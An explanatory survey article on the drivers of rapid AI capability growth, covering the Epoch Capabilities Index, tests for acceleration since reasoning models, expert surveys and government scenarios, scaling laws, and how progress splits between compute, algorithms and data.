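# What drives rapid change in AI capabilities: agency, proliferation and general intelligence

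## How AI capability is measured and what counts as rapid change

An AI capability is something an AI system can do when someone sets it up well, such as writing a working program or solving a mathematical olympiad problem. The most capable systems at a given time make up the frontier, which has advanced quickly since 2023. Researchers disagree about why. Some credit the computing power that companies put into AI, while others credit better methods, systems that act on their own over many steps, or AI that helps build its successors. They also disagree about whether the pace will last and whether it leads to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. These questions are hard to discuss sensibly without a measure of capability and a clear definition of faster progress.

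### Training a model and running it

Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, store what the network has learned. Developers give the network examples rather than writing rules into it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how training begins with pretraining. In this stage, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or sound. A language model learns to predict how a text continues. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model broad knowledge without fitting it for any particular job. The amount of calculation involved is called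 compute.

Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For some tasks, a program can check the output, such as whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. The model can then practise on huge numbers of these problems without a person judging each attempt. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

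Running a finished model also takes compute, and developers found they could improve results at this stage by training models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube, while one that reasoned first considered and rejected a pencil and a candle before arriving at a coffee bean. Models that reason before answering are called reasoning models. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

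### What capability is not

A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed scoring rule, and it can distinguish between models only within a certain range of capability. Outside that range, models can improve without their scores changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was much better than the original GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and the stronger o3, would probably both ace WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that models usually outgrow a benchmark in one to three years.

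Adoption is separate from capability, since a model is equally capable whether many or few people use it. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. In some countries more than half the population used them, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

Revenue growth can also speed up when capability growth does not. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, reports that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Yet outside estimates put Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Mythos, roughly on the existing trend in general capability. Much of the revenue pattern came from Anthropic's rising share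 of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Psychologists met the problem of unequal tests long ago. A pupil who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 90% on an easy exam, and an average of raw marks hides this. Their answer was item response theory, which, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. In its common two-parameter form the theory rests on one formula:

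P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of whoever is answering and b is the difficulty of the question, measured on the same scale. The slope a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

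This example shows how the formula links tests taken by different models. Suppose two tests both have slope 1, and the easy one is given a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on the easy test, which is σ(1), so its ability is 1. X scores 27% on the hard test, which is σ(−1), so that test has a difficulty of 2. Model Y takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its ability is 2. Because X's scores put both tests on the same scale, the formula also gives Y an expected score of 88% on the easy test.

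The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this on a large scale. It treats each benchmark as one item, so the left side of the formula becomes the model's expected score on the whole benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared error between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They did not use release dates or compute in the fit, so any upward trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

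The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch AI sets them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results for it, and by mid-2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks. An ECI of 142 means nothing on its own, but it can be related to benchmark results. For example, a version of GPT-5 mini with that score got 78% on a mock version of a well-known American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

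Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number simplifies what a model can do. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounts for about 81% of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images, and Google's Gemini models did better there. These differences probably arise because the companies prioritize different capabilities.

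A more serious worry is that developers can tune models to the benchmarks, which would make the index overstate what the models can do elsewhere. Epoch AI acknowledges this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, staff member Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's actual work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. So ECI is best read as a measure of how models compare on tests, and employers cannot use it to tell which jobs a model is ready to do.

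### Level, rate and acceleration

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on November 9, 2026, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A selection of models that led the field, or their part of it, shows how scores have changed over time.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
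| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

People confuse the level, rate and acceleration of numbers like these. The level is the frontier's current score, 174. The rate is how many points it rises per year, and a fast rate can stay constant for years. Acceleration is an increase in that rate.

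Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 onward and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. The first rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6. GPT-4 was unusually capable for its release date and Fable 5.2 may have been too, which is a good reason to prefer fitted lines to endpoints picked from the table. Those endpoints would make the contrast look much larger, with about 4 points gained in the 15 months after GPT-4 and 24 in the 15 months after GPT-5.

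Fable 5.2's score of 174 is not enough to show that progress is accelerating further. Epoch's reasoning line, fitted to data from before GPT-6 Astra, gives 168.0 for the week of Fable's release, so the model is about 6 points, or five months of progress, ahead of the trend. But its score is still within the 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point", which seems right. Todd was similarly cautious about Claude Mythos in the spring. Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months, but Todd thought the jump might be a fluke or the result of one unusually large training run.

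The scores are themselves uncertain. In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of each score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified error ranges as one reason for the change. The new method also lets Epoch compare models directly, and Epoch now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change hardly affected frontier scores. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that the outcome depends on how perfect results are treated, since the logistic curve never quite reaches 100%.

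Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the choice of scale. When Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. Steady growth in ECI would then mean exponential growth in task length, so the same models' progress would look steady on one scale and accelerating on the other.

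### Epoch's test for acceleration

The most careful attempt to settle the matter, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), used four measures of capability. The first was ECI, and the second was the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, at a 50% success rate and on a logarithmic scale. Epoch used the item-response formula to build the other two, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

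To each measure Epoch fitted eight curves, where y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | A change of pace at a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that creeps upward |
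| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | A rising pace, more or less steep depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, and measured the error. It then repeated this, adding one more model to the fitting data each time. The main measure was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch also checked how easily dropping individual observations changed the curves' ranking, and it prepared the data in four different ways, for example by including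 only record-setting models or by including every mainline release from three large developers. The broad conclusions held each time.

Three of the four measures (ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the best predictor was whether a model was a reasoning model. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

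This is good evidence that something changed in 2024, but weaker evidence about what changed. Within a few months, developers began to use much more compute when models answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning, and the test cannot separate the effects of these changes. The three measures are also not fully independent, since FrontierMath, for example, is used in both ECI and the mathematics index. The exact size of the speed-up is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found a rise from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15, with the break in April 2024, but warned that scores from before 2023 were very uncertain.

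Two straight lines describe a single acceleration to a faster, constant pace, while the exponential and hyperbolic curves describe a pace that keeps rising, as one would expect if each advance made the next one easier. The two lines did best overall, but several of the curves came close on individual measures, and Epoch does not claim to know the precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected.

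Epoch's larger caveat is that the three positive results are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where a program can check the answers, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires. Progress may have sped up much less in work where answers can't be checked automatically. Testing this would require benchmarks in other fields that can distinguish weak models from strong ones across several years of releases. Epoch names the shortage of wide-ranging benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

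## What experts name as the drivers of progress

Epoch AI's test could not show which of several changes sped up progress in 2024. Several research groups and government bodies have looked for causes another way, by asking experts what drives progress. The resulting lists differ a good deal, partly because experts disagree and partly because the organizations wanted to know different things.

### A test for drivers

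A driver of progress is a factor without which AI capabilities would have grown more slowly. The test for a candidate is how far the frontier would have advanced over the past few years with less of it, or none. The answer depends heavily on the details, as everyday events in the industry show.

Halving the price of using a model does not directly make the model more capable. Any effect on capability depends on why the company cut the price and what happens next. If the company found a way to run the model with half the computation, it could also let the model reason for longer at the old price, which often improves the results. If it gave up some profit to win customers, the effect is indirect at best, because the extra revenue might pay for a larger training run a year later.

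A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A good new scaffold can get a model through a task it used to fail, with no change to its weights. Since good set-up counts towards capability, a new scaffold passes the test. The case is weaker if any competent programmer could have written it in an afternoon, because then the model already had the ability and nobody had brought it out.

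A rival's release is harder to judge, since the test requires a guess about what competitors would otherwise have done. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek replicated many of the results of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in January 2025, a few months after o1's release. Without o1, DeepSeek might have taken much longer to try the method, or it might have been working towards it anyway. DeepSeek's release showed that even a very simple version of the method works, which may have helped other developers. It can't have helped OpenAI with o1's successor, o3, because o3's results had already come out in December 2024.

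The candidate drivers also play different roles in progress. Compute, data, methods and researchers are inputs, and so is money, which pays for most of the others. Agency, an AI system's ability to pursue a goal over many steps, is better described as a channel, because it turns a model's knowledge into finished work. Other drivers are feedbacks, in which current capability adds to future inputs. For example, AI can help with AI research, and revenue from customers can buy more chips. Proliferation, growth in the number of actors who can build or control capable models, begins as a consequence of progress. It becomes a feedback if the newcomers find methods that others adopt, or if they push the leaders to spend more.

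General intelligence is mostly a result of AI progress, so it does little to explain why models improved. It would also be a cause if it made further gains easier, for example if training in one field improved performance in others. There are hints that this happens. According to 80,000 Hours, o1 got better at legal reasoning, although OpenAI did not seem to have trained it for that.

The effects of different drivers of progress need not add up to 100%, though people who divide up the credit often forget this. If developers need both chips and people who know how to use them, taking away either would have stopped progress, so each accounts for all of it.

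### Asking researchers to imagine less

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers to imagine the past decade with half the researcher effort, half the funding, half the effort put into training data, half the progress in algorithms, or a smaller fall in the cost of computing hardware. For each change, respondents estimated, as a percentage, how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been. The questionnaire let them interpret "progress" as they naturally would.

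*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next round of the survey, held in autumn 2023. The 2,778 participants had all published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, although most questions went to only some of them. They thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. But the estimated effects of the five inputs were fairly close, and opinions about each varied widely. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, using data on research output and a simple economic model in which Moore's law, the long exponential fall in the cost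 of computing, is the primary driver.

The wording of the questions may have helped compute rank first. In the 2022 questionnaire, halving researcher effort meant 500 researchers instead of 1,000. For hardware, respondents had to imagine that costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. A fixed budget would then buy only a quarter as much computing as it actually did. If the 2023 survey kept this wording, respondents were comparing a three-quarters cut in computing with a one-half cut in researcher effort. The effect of funding is also hard to separate from the others, since less money would have meant fewer researchers and chips.

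Some respondents probably misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% about researchers implies that the field would have made no progress in ten years with half as many researchers, which is hard to believe. METR (2026) considers people's difficulty in answering complex quantitative questions accurately the most severe problem with surveys about AI. It still finds surveys worth running because they are cheap and can address questions that other methods can't.

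AI Impacts also chose the five inputs, so respondents who thought agents or AI-assisted research mattered could say so only in a comment box. Respondents in the 2023 round answered about a year before the first reasoning model came out, so their answers can't help explain the speed-up of 2024.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier expert survey, 51.2% of participants expected that unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of progress. Nearly half expected less than a doubling, presumably because they thought that ideas, data or people would then limit progress.

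Most of the researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run machine-learning experiments as the main constraint on faster progress in a future where advanced AI helps with the research. Forethought therefore treats compute as the main bottleneck. But compute could be the main bottleneck in the future even if better ideas drove most past progress.

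### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper by Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and others, describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. They make forecasts about AI every month, so the panel can track changes in opinion that a single survey would miss. They also explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three rounds produced 1.7 million words of explanation.

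The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 97 research staff from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. More than half were economists or think-tank researchers. They may be well placed to judge how AI will affect an economy, but many have probably never trained a large model. LEAP put the same questions to 58 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and to 1,022 members of the public.

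In its eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's published highlights include the panel's dates for AGI but not its answers to this question. The question is also about the future, so the answers may not identify what has driven progress so far. For example, an electricity shortage might block AGI in 2035 without having slowed progress yet, and a discovery that nobody has made yet might enable it.

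An earlier round shows more about how panelists think about causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on the fourth round, from November and December 2025. The institute designed that round around one proposed mechanism, in which AI improves the development of AI and capabilities explode as a result. Panelists forecast measures that this feedback might affect, including scores on hard programming problems, junior hiring at technology companies, company valuations per employee and the growth of data centres.

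Experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar numbers, but in their written explanations they disagreed deeply about the reasons. Some thought that high valuations and rapid data-centre construction were signs of a bubble. Others thought that better agents would let companies raise their revenues enormously without hiring more people. Forecasters with these opposing views could predict the same number of data centres while disagreeing completely about whether AI agents contributed, so we can infer very little about causes from a median forecast.

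The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented some answers as the probability of a given scenario, although the question had asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge events. The institute corrected the text after readers objected.

### Scenarios for governments

The lists that officials draw up for governments are shaped by the need to know what to prepare for. For the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The eight interview questions, which the paper lists, cover what AI will and won't be able to do by 2030, what evidence points either way, and whether different abilities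 will improve together. None is about what caused the progress so far.

The interviewees expected quick gains in mathematics, programming and agents that work in digital environments. They expected slower ones in robotics, creativity and long-range planning. They had little confidence in their ability to predict the overall pace, and Hobbs and colleagues kept four scenarios open without giving any of them a probability:

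- Progress stalls, and AI in 2030 can do roughly what it could in 2025.
- Progress slows, and AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- Progress continues, and AI does many professional tasks in digital environments that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks.

The paper uses information up to October 2025, and its first scenario is now out of date. Frontier models already score well above the 2025 level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so progress could now stall only at a higher level.

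The paper's claims about causes come mainly from its review of published research. Hobbs and colleagues call the growth of models, training compute and data the central driver of frontier progress over the last decade. For 2024 and 2025, they add reasoning training and the extra compute that models use when they answer. This account is compatible with all four scenarios, because experts can agree on what drove past progress without knowing how long progress will last.

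Hobbs and colleagues treat agency as an ability that developers may or may not manage to make robust. They list the use of AI in AI development among the inputs, although the size of this input depends on how good AI already is, which creates a feedback loop. They group diffusion, the spread of access to AI, with other social and economic influences, and note that slow returns from adoption could weaken investment while fast returns could strengthen it. They leave open how proliferation affects progress, since the concentration of money, computing power and talent in a few companies could speed it up or slow it down.

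British officials used a broader list. In the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came out on June 15, they built five scenarios from six "critical uncertainties":

- capability
- distribution and model access
- security
- adoption
- labour displacement
- global cooperation

This list includes only factors that were both highly important for the future of AI and highly uncertain. It would leave out a factor that everyone expected to keep growing at a known rate, no matter how much progress that factor was driving. Several items on the list, such as labour displacement, are effects of AI. The inputs appear under "capability", where the officials ask whether compute, data or algorithms will constrain progress.

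The way the scenarios were made is another reason not to read causes into them. For the first version, in 2023, the Government Office for Science worked with more than 70 experts and five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Officials discarded the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps most of this framework but treats labour displacement as a separate sixth item and entirely rewrites the scenarios. In one of them, "Open Frontier", many companies and countries compete at the frontier, yet progress slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In "Take-Off", progress is fastest and the United States controls access to the leading systems. The officials chose these combinations to test policies against, so they are not evidence that proliferation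 fails to speed up progress.

### Four drivers, or two

80,000 Hours has the list that fits the idea of a driver best. Benjamin Todd wrote the article in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. It names four factors:

- pretraining larger base models
- reinforcement learning, which teaches the models to reason
- test-time compute, which lets a finished model think for longer
- agent scaffolding, which lets it complete tasks with many steps

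Todd names more computing power and better algorithms as the broader causes underlying these four factors, with a growing research workforce driving the improvement in algorithms. The four factors are largely ways developers have found to use their compute, so counting compute as a fifth would be a mistake.

The drivers can also substitute for one another. Todd says that the growth of pretraining has slowed somewhat because developers found newer methods that worked even better. Had reinforcement learning failed, developers would probably have used more of their chips for pretraining, and progress would have slowed by less than the gains from reinforcement learning suggest. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four drivers have kept working so far. This supports the list as a forecast, but progress might have been nearly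 as fast with only three of them.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also lists four trends, but different ones: better hardware, more efficient algorithms and data use, rising investment, and new training paradigms. It says these trends reinforce each other, since more compute lets researchers try more algorithms. If that is right, the question from AI Impacts has no clear answer, because a decade with less computing would also have produced fewer new methods.

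Compute and better methods appear in every one of these lists. Agency, proliferation and general intelligence get much less consistent treatment.

| Source | Agency | Proliferation | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Not among the five inputs | Not among the five inputs | An outcome to date, as "high-level machine intelligence" |
| Hobbs and colleagues | An uncertain ability, as "robust agentic behaviour" | A background influence that could help or hinder | A variant of the accelerating scenario |
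| Government Office for Science | Part of adoption, as the autonomy people grant to AI | A critical uncertainty, as "distribution and model access" | The upper end of the capability scale |
| 80,000 Hours | A driver, as "agent scaffolding" | Not among the four drivers | The outcome that the article tries to date |
| Centre for Future Generations | A result, as "autonomous task completion" | Not among the four trends | A result, as broader capabilities |

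Only 80,000 Hours treats agency as a driver. Proliferation is prominent only in the British list, probably because governments have to care who controls powerful AI whether or not that affects the pace of progress. None of these sources counts general intelligence as a cause.

### How much the agreement is worth

These groups of experts are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same conclusion alone. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people, including Bengio, and they also thank the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads. The Government Office for Science cites that same report. Both government exercises rely on METR's measurements of task length and on Epoch AI's data. The Centre for Future Generations also takes its figure for the growth of training compute from Epoch, so some of the agreement about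 compute comes from using the same source.

The choice of experts also matters. Eight of the nine OECD interviewees worked at universities and the other at the UK's AI Security Institute, so none represented a company that builds frontier models. Company staff would know more about what went into recent models, but they also have a commercial interest in the belief that more investment brings more progress. Researchers who have spent their careers on algorithms might be biased toward crediting algorithms.

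The biggest problem, even with a perfect sample, is that no one can check the experts' answers. That would require knowing how AI would have progressed over a decade in which chips stayed expensive or half the researchers did something else. Developers can, however, change one factor and hold the rest constant. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI let o1 think for 100 times longer than normal on coding problems and found that its accuracy kept rising. This is much better evidence that test-time compute can improve results than an expert's opinion is. But it doesn't show how much less progress the industry would have made without test-time compute, because developers would have used the same chips and working hours for something else.

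## Computing power, data and better methods

Developers can measure what compute contributes by training the same kind of model several times with different amounts of compute and comparing the results. Experiments like this have produced scaling laws, which are formulas for how performance improves as models and training runs grow. Most attempts to estimate how much progress comes from computing power and how much from better methods start from these laws.

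### Scaling laws

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with a model called Chinchilla:

L = F + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the network. D is the number of tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that the model trains on. F is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate F and the constants a, b, α and β from experiments.

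Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found it best to increase both at the same rate. When developers do this, the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in small models, so ten times as much compute removes about 19% of that part of the loss. The next tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left, so steady progress requires exponential growth in compute.

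According to Bengio and colleagues, performance has followed scaling laws across six orders of magnitude of model size. But these laws are patterns in past experiments, and nobody has proved that they must continue. They also predict loss, which is only loosely related to what customers will pay for. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, even though it improved about as much as scaling laws implied.

### Splitting the credit

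Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a training run of 10^25 operations that uses it has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 operations.

Analysts can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data. They have no similar way to estimate the quality of a company's methods, so they usually infer it by calculating how much the extra compute should have improved a model and crediting methods with the rest of the improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth that remains after counting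 extra workers and machines. Both approaches share a weakness, which is that anything the analyst omits or miscounts looks like better technology.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be measured on a logarithmic scale, such as in doublings. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings and threefold growth is 1.58, so compute accounts for about 59% of the total. If methods improve sixfold a year instead, effective compute grows 30-fold and the share of compute falls to about 47%. Whether compute or methods contributed more therefore depends on how fast methods improve, which researchers know poorly.

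The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining halved about every eight months. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain is 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

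Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, now thinks the true rate is higher. His best guess, including refinement after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He also reports a serious objection to the 2024 study, which assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill of METR has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

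MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least compute any developer had used to reach a given capability. This measures how quickly others can catch up, so it is less informative about progress at the frontier. Catching up is often easier than leading, partly because a later developer can train on the outputs of a stronger model.

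| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth of effective compute | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, from the data behind the ECI | 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% |
| MIRI, for catching up | 16- to 60-fold | 80- to 300-fold | 37% to 28% |

Some estimates of progress are similar even though they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists Ho's figure next to a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another estimate of about threefold. The threefold estimate is based on the falling price of running models, which need not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train them. Comparisons of individual models can also give absurd results.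 GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to about 244-million-fold a year.

Growth in compute comes from both cheaper hardware and higher spending. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year and that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold. With threefold progress in methods, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 38% of this growth and cheaper hardware for only 17%. The falling cost of computing therefore contributes least of the three, although it ranked first in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Cheaper computing probably encouraged some of the spending, though, so its full effect may be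 larger than 17%.

### How much of it is data?

Better data may be the largest part of what analysts call better methods across the field, as Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily and add text written by other models. Beren thinks real algorithmic advances have recently begun to matter more, including those that made reinforcement learning work. The success of reinforcement learning also depended partly on data, because a model can only learn from rewards if it already gets some answers right.

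*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, compares the gains from newer data with those from newer model recipes. Patel and Han chose one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for switching from the oldest recipe to the newest.

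These savings overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but Patel and Han saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, when they used both the newest data and the newest recipe. The balance between data and recipe could also be different at the frontier, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality.

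The experiment also understates the contribution of recipes. Many changes to model design save no compute in a small run but stop a large one from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Growth accounting attributes the larger runs to compute, even though these changes made them possible.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), is more sceptical about data quality. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest version of GPT-2 on one benchmark with less than a tenth of the original training tokens. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with many passes through a small collection of text, while Karpathy made one pass through a larger collection. Gundlach suspects that better data quality, with the amount of text held fixed, brought only a two- to fourfold gain over the period.

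### The "secret sauce" study

Companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a leading model owes more to its developer's skill or to its size. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to find out with statistics. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Then they fitted this regression:

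ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The term ν is specific to each developer and represents its "secret sauce", while ε is the remainder for each model.

The estimate of β was 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing the other terms by β converts them into equivalent changes in compute. For the last period δ was 0.69, so the improvement in shared methods since the first period had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. All of this gain came between the first period and the second, which began in late 2023.

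Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on synthetic text, which may explain some of its lead. Even among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for release date.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. The best model in their data for the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best for the last was GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The regression predicts that this increase would raise the score by more than it actually rose, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than is typical of OpenAI models.

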